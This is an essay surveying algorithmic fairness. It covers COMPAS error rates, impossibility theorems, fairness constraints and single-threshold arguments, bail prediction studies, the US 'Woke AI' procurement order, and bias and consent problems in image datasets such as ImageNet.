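These theorems came out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe (now Equivant) that rates defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and official records. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. As *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". They judged that 7,214 people had enough follow-up to count the errors.

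| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row in reply, where the figures are nearly equal and the small difference goes the other way. Other researchers confirmed that the score was well calibrated by race.

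Both sides could be right because they were answering different questions. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly scored as high risk, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. A judge cares about how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend, which differed little by race. With base rates of reoffending as far apart as 51% and 39%, no realistic score could have satisfied both.

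Chouldechova shows how unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a higher-risk score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend is that amount multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If the score added a year, these Black defendants would get sentences about two and a half months longer on average. Longer criminal records explain only part of the difference in false positive rates. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

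ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars had independently found the conflict. The headline is slightly overstated, because the identity requires some gap in error rates but not the particular gap COMPAS produced. COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended and 52% of the white ones. If it had flagged 52% of reoffenders in both groups and kept the precision in the table, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 33% instead of 45%.

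Using equal precision as the standard was also a choice. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a Black defendant rated higher-risk was more likely to reoffend than a white defendant with the same rating. Requiring both equal precision and equal false positive rates would have made COMPAS miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

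The data have a flaw that almost everyone overlooked for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had already reoffended. The file therefore had 998 too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate is unaffected, because it depends only on people who didn't reoffend and the mistake added none of those. Precision depends on the proportion of reoffenders, so the figures in the bottom row of the table are too high, and presumably those in the top row are as well. ProPublica's main finding still holds. All of these figures count arrests, though, and many people who commit crimes are never arrested.

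### Before, during and after training

Once developers have chosen a definition of fairness, they can try to satisfy it by changing the data, the training or the decisions based on the model's scores.

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published a standard method for changing the data in 2012. It gives each training example a weight that depends on its group and its outcome:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\;Y=y)}.$$

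In our example, 35% of all 2,000 people reoffend. Each reoffender in Group A gets a weight of 0.7 and each person who does not reoffend gets 1.3, while in Group B the weights are 1.75 and about 0.81. With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 35%. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat membership in Group A, or any proxy for it, as a predictor of reoffending. Reweighting makes sense if one believes the gap in the records is false, perhaps because police watch one group more closely. If the gap is real, the new scores will be too low for Group A and too high for Group B.

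Training normally looks for the model with the smallest total error. A constrained version looks for the smallest error among models that also keep a gap between groups below some limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{error}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |FPR_a(\theta)-FPR_b(\theta)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Alekh Agarwal and colleagues gave a general method for this in 2018. The program trains a model and measures the gap between groups. If Group A has too many false positives, the program increases the penalty for those errors and trains another model, repeating this many times. The final rule chooses at random among these models, with probabilities that keep the average gap within a limit, $\varepsilon$, apart from a small error. The developer has to set $\varepsilon$, so anyone who reads the code can see how much unfairness the system tolerates.

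Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust the thresholds afterwards. For each group, they plot a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Where the two curves cross, setting a different threshold for each group gives both groups the same error rates. If the curves don't cross at a useful point, the method uses two thresholds for a group and decides at random, with set odds, for people who score between them. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve and needs no randomization. The adjustment requires only the scores, outcomes and groups of past cases, so a court could apply it to software whose workings are secret.

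But the court would have to know each defendant's group when it decides, and *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* warns that US judges might well find group-specific thresholds illegal. The adjusted predictions can also be no better for any group than the model's predictions are for the group it predicts worst. If our court had only the yes-or-no flags and wanted to keep catching 70% of reoffenders in both groups, it could equalise the false positive rates only by flagging another 180 harmless people in Group B. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor predictions hurt whoever uses them and so give that user a reason to collect better data about the group the model predicts worst. That seems right for a bank that loses money on bad loans, but it's less obvious for a court, because those 180 people would be harmed first.

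### When the groups are small

The rates so far have been exact, but an auditor usually has only a sample. In a sample, the model's false positive rate for Group B, 60 in 800 or 7.5%, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 9.5%. Suppose the auditor then looks only at women over 60 in Group B and finds 40 harmless people, three of whom the model flagged. The rate is again 7.5%, but the interval now runs from about 3% to 20%, which is compatible with anything from excellent to rather bad treatment.

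After adjusting for criminal history, age and several other factors, ProPublica's analysis estimated that the odds of a higher-risk score were about four times as high for Native American defendants as for white ones. The data included so few Native Americans that the 95% confidence interval, calculated from ProPublica's standard error, runs from odds slightly lower than those of white defendants to odds 18 times as high.

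Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the usual practice of comparing one number with a fixed cut-off raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. This matters more as auditors divide people by race, sex and age together, since every division shrinks the groups. Ferrara proposes a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. Each group size then has a smallest disparity that auditors can detect, and they have to admit that they don't know whether smaller ones exist. This is honest, but any statistical test will protect the smallest minorities least.

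### Rerunning a decision

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes a more ambitious case for formal methods, starting with how hard it is to prove discrimination by people. When a woman sues over a job rejection, a court has to work out why the manager rejected her. He may lie or, worse, may not know, since psychologists have found that people often invent reasons for their choices afterwards and believe them.

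Hiring software leaves better evidence of unfairness than a human recruiter does. It consists of one program that learns from past cases and another that scores new applicants. An investigator can look up the target outcome and the data that the learning program was given. She can also run the scoring program to see what it does, which she couldn't learn from reading its code. She can then change one thing in an applicant's file and compare the scores, a test she can't repeat on a recruiter who has already read the file. With Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, for example, she could delete the word "women's" from a CV and score it again.

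This lets her break a gap between groups into parts. Some of it may come from the choice of target, and she can measure that by retraining our hiring company's model to predict who stays for three years instead of who gets a top rating. Some may come from the inputs, or from a training procedure that failed to find the best model. Whatever remains reflects disadvantages applicants had before they applied. Those disadvantages may call for a remedy, though perhaps not from this employer.

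Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that a model sometimes needs data on race to be fair. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than those students deserve. A model that uses race can learn that Black students get better college grades than their letters predict, and correct for it. Without data on race, the model has to interpret the same letter the same way for every student.

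Their other argument is that formal methods make institutions more honest about trade-offs. If a college would have to accept slightly lower first-year grades to admit more minority students, an admissions committee can make that trade for decades without stating it, but building a model requires putting a number on it. The COMPAS dispute supports this argument. Northpointe and ProPublica each had a reasonable idea of fairness, and it took a formula to show that nobody could satisfy both. People can now argue about which kind of error is worse, which seems better than arguing about whether the company is racist.

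Kleinberg and colleagues say it is naive, even dangerous, to think that software is neutral. They agree with the critics that bias enters through human choices about targets and data. They want the law to require developers to keep records of those choices, along with the training data, for investigators to examine. Without such rules, they concede, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is today.

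COMPAS shows how much depends on those rules. Reporters could count its mistakes because Florida has strong open-records laws and the county had kept the scores. They never had the formula, which other researchers have since tried to reconstruct from the data. This gap is serious because Hardt and colleagues prove that outcomes, groups and scores aren't enough to identify discrimination. They describe two imaginary scoring systems, one of which marks people down for something like the language they speak at home, which helps predict whether they'll repay a loan only by revealing their group. The other uses only their wealth, which does affect repayment. Only the first looks like profiling, yet the statistics can be identical, so any test that uses only those three quantities must give the same result for both.

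Detecting a problem doesn't fix it. After ProPublica's investigation and the papers that followed, Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

### Bail in New York

Defenders of algorithms also argue that better predictions can help disadvantaged groups without any fairness constraint. Their main evidence comes from New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on past cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, also titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the risk of failing to appear was the only legal basis for such decisions in the city's non-felony cases.

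Comparing the model's choices with the judges' is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got round part of this problem because some judges are more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released. Both groups' outcomes are on record, so they can be compared without guesswork. If fewer of the model's 80 missed their court dates, the model chose better than the strict judge.

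In the researchers' simulations, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that the largest benefits would go to Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports similar results from national data and suggests that judges err by treating irrelevant details as informative.

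These effects are large, but no judge released anybody because of them. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, so the word is misleading. The 42% figure depends on releasing people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved by looking at released defendants with similar files. If a judge jailed someone for a good reason that wasn't in the file, the estimate is too optimistic. The study also left out the amount of bail, which judges can set instead of simply choosing between release and jail. The model also wouldn't equalise error rates. If one group misses court more often than another, Chouldechova's identity applies to the model as it does to COMPAS.

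Later studies also find that judges make mistakes, though it's less clear how many judges do. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct (described in Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*), and the true share could be much higher. Courts usually give judges an algorithm's score as advice, which they can overrule. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. A court that adopted the New York model but left the final decision to its judges would therefore probably get much less than the simulated gain.

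## The case against fairness constraints

A court that adopted the New York bail model would rank defendants by risk and jail everyone above some cut-off. On one view this policy is already fair, because an institution should make the best prediction it can from the information it has and apply one threshold to everybody. If the court then adjusts the results to give two groups the same error rates, it has to treat equally risky people differently because of their group.

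### One threshold

The best-known defence of this view comes from two Stanford researchers, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They derive the threshold from costs and benefits. Let $r$ be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, $b$ the value of preventing that crime and $c$ the cost of jailing someone. Jailing the defendant does more good than harm if

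$$r\,b>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r>\frac{c}{b}.$$

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as jailing a person does harm, the expected benefit of jailing someone outweighs the harm only when their chance of committing a crime is above 50%. As long as the harms and benefits are the same for everybody, using a different threshold for one group would mean jailing some people when the harm outweighs the expected benefit, or releasing some when it doesn't.

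A small example shows how this affects error rates. Suppose Groups C and D have 100 defendants each, and the court knows whether each defendant's risk of reoffending is 60% or 20%. Group C has 50 people at each level, while Group D has 20 at 60% and 80 at 20%. With a threshold of 50%, the court jails everyone at 60% and nobody at 20%.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed, and would have reoffended | 30 | 12 |
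| Jailed, but harmless | 20 | 8 |
| Released, and reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Released, and harmless | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

A harmless person in Group C is three times as likely to go to jail as one in Group D, even though the court treats equally risky people in the two groups the same way. The whole gap arises because the groups have different numbers of people at each level of risk. The court could close it by jailing 20 of the low-risk people in Group D, 16 of them harmless, while releasing people in Group C with the same risk. It could instead release two thirds of the high-risk people in Group C.

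Error rates can mislead about whether a court holds two groups to the same standard, a problem economists call *infra-marginality*. The standard depends on how risky the least risky person jailed from each group is, but error rates also average in everyone far from that margin. The problem is older than the debate about algorithms, because researchers have long looked for police bias by comparing how often searches of different groups succeed. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that this comparison can mislead in practice. It proposed a test that estimates each group's distribution of risk together with the threshold that the police applied to that group.

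### What equal error rates cost

Corbett-Davies and Goel tried the same exercise on ProPublica's data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose society is willing to jail four people to prevent one violent crime, so the best policy is to jail defendants whose risk is at least 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates is then to set the threshold at 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard only makes sense if their threshold is the lower one.) Courts would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk, both contrary to the 25% standard. Since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, the extra crime would mostly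 harm Black communities.

A developer can meet a requirement for equal error rates by making predictions worse. Hardt and colleagues hoped the requirement would push developers to collect better data on the group with more errors. But in Broward County, the predictions were no worse for Black defendants. A randomly chosen Black reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen Black non-reoffender 76% of the time, compared with 75% for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the false positive rates equal by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together, which lowered the 76% to 57%. Guessing would give 50%.

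A group's false positive rate can even fall when the group is treated worse. Suppose the police start arresting people from Group C for minor drug offences, and the court releases them because they pose no risk of violence. After 120 such arrests, the group's false positive rate has fallen from 20 in 60 to 20 in 180, or 11%, the same as Group D's. The court jails the same people as before, and 120 others now have an arrest on their record.

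Corbett-Davies and Goel are just as critical of leaving protected attributes out of a model. Women in Broward County who scored 7 on COMPAS reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, so a court with one cut-off on that score would hold women to a harsher standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court approved the practice in 2016. Calibration is not enough either. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone and ignore their incomes. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to turn away nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones. On this view, a single threshold is fair only if the score makes full use of the information the institution has.

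The rewritten 2023 version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and three colleagues, begins with screening for diabetes, which is somewhat more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). If doctors tested everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. They could test 75% of both groups by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and some white patients would have one that wasn't worth the trouble. The paper proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy satisfies neither demographic parity nor equal false positive rates.

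The diabetes case is persuasive because the patient who has to take the test also benefits from it. Bail is different because a harmless defendant is jailed for other people's safety. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the burdens and benefits mostly fall within one community, but that does not compensate the 20 harmless people from Group C. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) defends the use of error rates in terms of people's own welfare. It establishes conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to a form of *envy-freeness*, the idea that nobody should prefer the treatment another group gets.

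Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds are sometimes justified. A court might reasonably set a higher one for single parents, because jailing them does more harm, and lending standards that vary by group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. For college admissions, where places are scarce and people disagree about the value of diversity, the 2023 version of their paper recommends weighing the consequences of each policy directly. It argues that the popular fairness formulas can produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise have had.

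### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that the problem goes beyond unequal base rates, which all of these examples have. He imagines that everybody receives a coin at random and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm has to predict who will get heads. It reports the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. The algorithm makes mistakes because the tosses are random, but no other method would do as well on average.

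Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, Room A gets 9 heads from the first group and 1 from the second, and Room B gets 6 and 4.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads | 50% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
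| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |

Hedden checks eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and the algorithm predicting the coin flips violates all but calibration. It does so because the coins in Room A are easier to predict. The impossibility theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues don't explain the violations, since the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm treats nobody worse because of their room. A criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate isn't necessary for fairness, so Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary.

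The law professor Deborah Hellman had defended a version of the error-rate comparison a year earlier, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She recommends comparing the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives. In our example, the court jails 33% of the harmless people in Group C and releases 25% of the reoffenders. In Group D it jails 11% of the harmless people and releases 57% of the reoffenders, so it errs towards release for Group D and towards jail for Group C.

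Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. She would remedy it by making predictions more accurate. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, she would let a model use race to do this, because a factor such as unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Hedden accepts that violating one of his ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness, so his view is closer to Hellman's than it first appears. But he finds calibration a plausible requirement of fairness, while she thinks it is the wrong kind of measure.

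Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and two colleagues responded to Hedden. *People are not coins* (2023), Hertweck's summary, argues that "morally distinct types of predictions necessitate different fairness constraints." A defendant's score from a tool like COMPAS describes how other people with similar files behaved, whereas a coin's label describes that particular coin. Two defendants with the same score can therefore have quite different chances of reoffending, for reasons that nobody recorded.

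Hedden also deliberately removed history from his example. As he acknowledges, nobody has ever oppressed people for being in Room A, and the room doesn't influence which coin anyone gets. He offers a second version in which real people, some of whom acquired their characteristics unfairly, are randomly assigned to the two rooms. The algorithm still treats nobody unfairly because of their room. But both versions depend on random assignment, and people don't get a race at random after the rest of their lives have taken shape. Someone could hold that equal error rates are necessary for fairness only between groups that a society ranks, and no example with random rooms can refute that.

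In an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), the legal scholar Ben Eidelson described the concern that if a society distributes merit unjustly, an algorithm that identifies merit correctly will reflect the injustice and may extend it, while a lottery would do neither. This concern grows as predictions become more accurate.

Hedden would rather fix that injustice at its source. He gives the analogy of a city that wants to charge drivers for using busy roads. If the charge is hard on poor drivers, the city can cut their taxes and keep the charge. He concedes that such remedies are often politically impossible, and that an institution may then have good reason to change even a fair algorithm. He also suggests that courts or banks might use different thresholds for different groups. His argument therefore supports accurate prediction but not a single threshold for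 all groups.

### "Woke AI"

The political case against fairness constraints draws more on image generation than on decision thresholds. In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of historical figures got Black Vikings, a female pope and Founding Fathers of several races. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. PULSE had earlier made the opposite mistake when it turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into the face of a white man.

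President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites the episode without naming Google. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI" and tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can meet this visibility requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. A vendor that breaks the contract and does not correct the breach may have to pay for the model's removal.

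The Office of Management and Budget turned this into rules for buyers in December. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their procedures by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must ask each vendor for

- its acceptable use policy,
- a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests,
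- guidance for users, and
- a way to report answers that violate the principles.

They can also ask for more, such as the results of testing the model with matched pairs of political questions. The memo sets no limit on how much the paired answers can differ. It exempts national security systems but encourages compliance for them too. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that the memo reads like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears in it only as part of the order's title. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly about DEI. But Vought leaves out the words "such as DEI" when he quotes the neutrality principle.

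By late 2026, the order had mostly produced paperwork for vendors. The Department of Energy issued its own letter in May 2026, under the same title as Vought's memo. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with contract templates (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the Pentagon can adapt the wording to the product and its risks.

The order and the statistical argument both object to adjusting a system's output to get the right mix of groups, but they otherwise have little in common, and someone could accept either without the other. The order is about language models and has no rule about thresholds or error rates. A separate order, against disparate-impact liability, is closer to the dispute over scores. The first order also lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Corbett-Davies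 and Goel, by contrast, write that past social and economic discrimination helped to produce the difference in reoffending rates, and they want models to use race or sex where this improves a prediction.

Accuracy is also a less complete guide for generating pictures than for making bail decisions. A picture of the Founding Fathers can be accurate or inaccurate, but a request for a picture of a nurse doesn't refer to a particular person, so a developer still has to decide how often the nurse should be a man.

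### What the records measure

The case for one threshold assumes that the recorded outcome is a fair measure of what matters. In the example, a risk of 60% meant a 60% chance of committing a crime, but real court records show arrests rather than crimes. Suppose the police catch every reoffender in Group C and only half of those in Group D. A defendant from Group D with a true risk of 60% would then have a recorded risk of 30%. The court would release him and jail an equally dangerous person from Group C, while applying the same threshold to both. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a system's decisions depart from those of a single threshold, but the calculation requires each person's true probability of the outcome, which courts don't have.

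Corbett-Davies and Goel call mismeasured outcomes "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They advise choosing outcomes that the records capture well. They trust arrests for violent crime more than arrests for drugs, because the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime is in line with what victims report. They also say that in lending, a missed payment is exactly the event the bank wants to predict.

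Critics such as Birhane doubt that careful choice goes far enough, because officials' records reflect whom the officials investigated. Hellman is suspicious of the data whenever the balance of errors differs between groups. The economist Maximilian Kasy objects even when the records are perfect. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), he argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias adopt the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. A missed payment, for example, measures what a loan cost the bank, but not how a loan would have affected an applicant the bank turned down.

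## Do training datasets and their categories encode hierarchy?

Someone has to label photographs of people before a model can learn to describe them, because photographs don't come with a recorded outcome the way loans do when a borrower repays or misses a payment. The best-documented example of such labeling is ImageNet, the picture database whose contest a neural network won in 2012. One of its labels for people was "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and the pictures under it included one of a child in sunglasses.

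### How a child became a "loser"

The label came from WordNet, a dictionary that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University started writing in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree, so that "coffee table" sits under "table". Because it covers the English language, it includes insults. The researchers who built ImageNet in 2009 used its nouns as a list of things to find pictures of. They left out entries whose definitions carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insults had no warning.

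Software then looked up each noun in image search engines. Only about 10% of the results were right, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), so the team paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to check them. More than 50,000 workers went through over 160 million pictures, according to Yang and colleagues. Each worker saw one noun, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. The workers didn't choose the labels. This method works well for "Burmese cat", but for "loser" a worker could only decide whether somebody looked like one, and people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. The team required more agreement for harder words, but with so many pictures, some wrong matches got through.

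The search engines also introduced bias. A search for "Bahamian" mostly returned people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers correctly confirmed that these people were Bahamian, and a model trained on the results would learn to recognise the costume.

*Excavating AI*, published by Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen in September 2019, describes what they found in the categories for people. A pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel a "kleptomaniac". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, though a person's appearance doesn't show their academic rank. Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from looks. They also trained a model only on the people categories and let the public upload photographs to it, which produced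 insulting results.

Hardly anyone else had a reason to train such a model. Most researchers used the contest's 1,000 categories, and only three were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The insults are therefore good evidence about how the dataset's makers worked but weak evidence about the models other people built with it. Even so, Yang and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on the contest pictures made mistakes that fit racial stereotypes.

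### From 2,832 categories to 130

Yang's team, which included two of ImageNet's creators, had been reviewing the people categories since 2018. Twelve graduate students marked a category "unsafe" if it was offensive in itself or could offend when misapplied, as with religion or sexual orientation. Crowd workers then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to picture, and the team recommended against training on any that scored below 4.

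| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The ratings are rough. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although a daughter looks like any other girl or woman. The researchers also trained a network on 143 of the safe categories, and it was right 64% of the time on the easily pictured ones and 53% on the others. One of its best results was 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those pictures showed old artefacts, which are easy to tell from photographs of people. So a model can predict a label accurately even when the label describes nothing visible in a person.

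In the categories that survived, on average 6% of the labels for skin colour were "dark". This rose to 66% for "rapper" and to 52% for "first lady", the latter because most of the pictures were of Michelle Obama. The team designed a tool that would delete pictures from over-represented groups until a category was balanced. They chose not to publish the labels for each picture, since a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person. They admit that this prevents anyone from using the labels to compare a model's error rates between groups, which is the main use technical fairness researchers would want to make of them.

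In March 2021 ImageNet's maintainers announced that they had removed 2,702 of the people categories, leaving 130. They kept the 1,000 categories used in the ImageNet contest but made a version of the contest's pictures with blurred faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues found faces in 17% of the contest's 1.4 million pictures, although nearly all its categories are animals or objects. Blurring the faces lowered the accuracy of object recognition by at most about one percentage point.

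Crawford and Paglen applauded the clean-up as a first step, in a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019). They doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could go.

### Nobody asked

Other datasets shared ImageNet's faults because they had used the same dictionary. One was 80 Million Tiny Images, from researchers at MIT and New York University. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found racist and sexist slurs among its labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with one slur for Black people. Prabhu and Birhane also found that a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had condemned.

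The pictures in Tiny Images measure 32 pixels by 32. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems* (2020), its creators said that even inspecting every picture by hand wouldn't guarantee that all the offensive ones were removed. They withdrew the dataset and asked everybody to delete their copies.

Prabhu and Birhane also objected to the lack of consent, which changing the labels cannot fix. They list six large image collections, including ImageNet and Tiny Images, and give the number of pictures taken with consent as zero for each. Many datasets rely on Creative Commons licences, but these settle only copyright, and the person in a photograph is often not the one who licensed it. The researchers found about 60 pictures in ImageNet's contest set that were pornographic or taken without the subject's knowledge, including some taken up women's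 skirts. Using a commercial face-search website, they could easily identify people in such pictures, including teachers and doctors.

In their audit, Prabhu and Birhane also counted men and women, using software that guesses gender from faces. They call such software scientifically flawed, but used it because counting men and women in a million pictures requires some way of sorting them.

Withdrawing a dataset also creates problems. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb, which held about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, including several critics of surveillance. Crawford and Paglen point out that copies of withdrawn datasets stay in use, while outsiders can no longer trace a fault in a working system back to its source.

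### The Japanese photographs

Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE, a collection of photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions, to show how a training set works. They described it as a tool for teaching machines to recognise emotions, and listed assumptions they found in it, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state and that a face reliably shows what a person feels.

Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with two psychologists, says in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) that nearly every statement in this passage is false. He writes that they took the pictures in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how the brain's visual system represents faces. They asked volunteers to pose expressions and made no claim about what the volunteers felt. Sixty observers then rated every picture on all six emotions, and the dataset's accompanying file includes a warning that no expression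 is purely one emotion. The ratings hardly suggest that faces are easy to read, since only 25% of the "fear" poses got their highest rating for fear. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants recognised one pose as anger, compared with 34% of Americans.

Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of doing what they condemned. They exhibited more than a hundred of the pictures in Milan without asking, which broke the terms of use and, he argues, violated the volunteers' informed consent. The journal *AI & Society* had reprinted their essay but had removed it from its website by the summer of 2021, and it later published a correction by Crawford and Paglen.

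Lyons is right about why the pictures exist, and critics should probably read a dataset's documentation before inferring its purpose from its labels. But his own account also shows that the pictures were later used for something else. In 1997 a visiting researcher suggested training a neural network to classify them, and Lyons's group worked with him on it, treating the expression each person had been asked to pose as the correct answer. JAFFE then became a common benchmark for expression-recognition software, which surprised Lyons, and by 2007 he was warning people not to confuse such work with recognising emotion. Crawford and Paglen's criticism fits many of JAFFE's users much better than its creators.

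### Nearly six times the data

Since about 2021, developers have trained image models on far larger collections that nobody labels by hand. The best-known public ones, from the German non-profit LAION, consist of links to pictures on the web, each paired with the text that the web page supplied to describe it. LAION-400M has 400 million pairs, and the English part of its successor, LAION-2B-en, has 2.32 billion. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an early audit of LAION-400M, found pornography and racist slurs in it. Developers have often hoped that making datasets larger would reduce the effect of bad examples.

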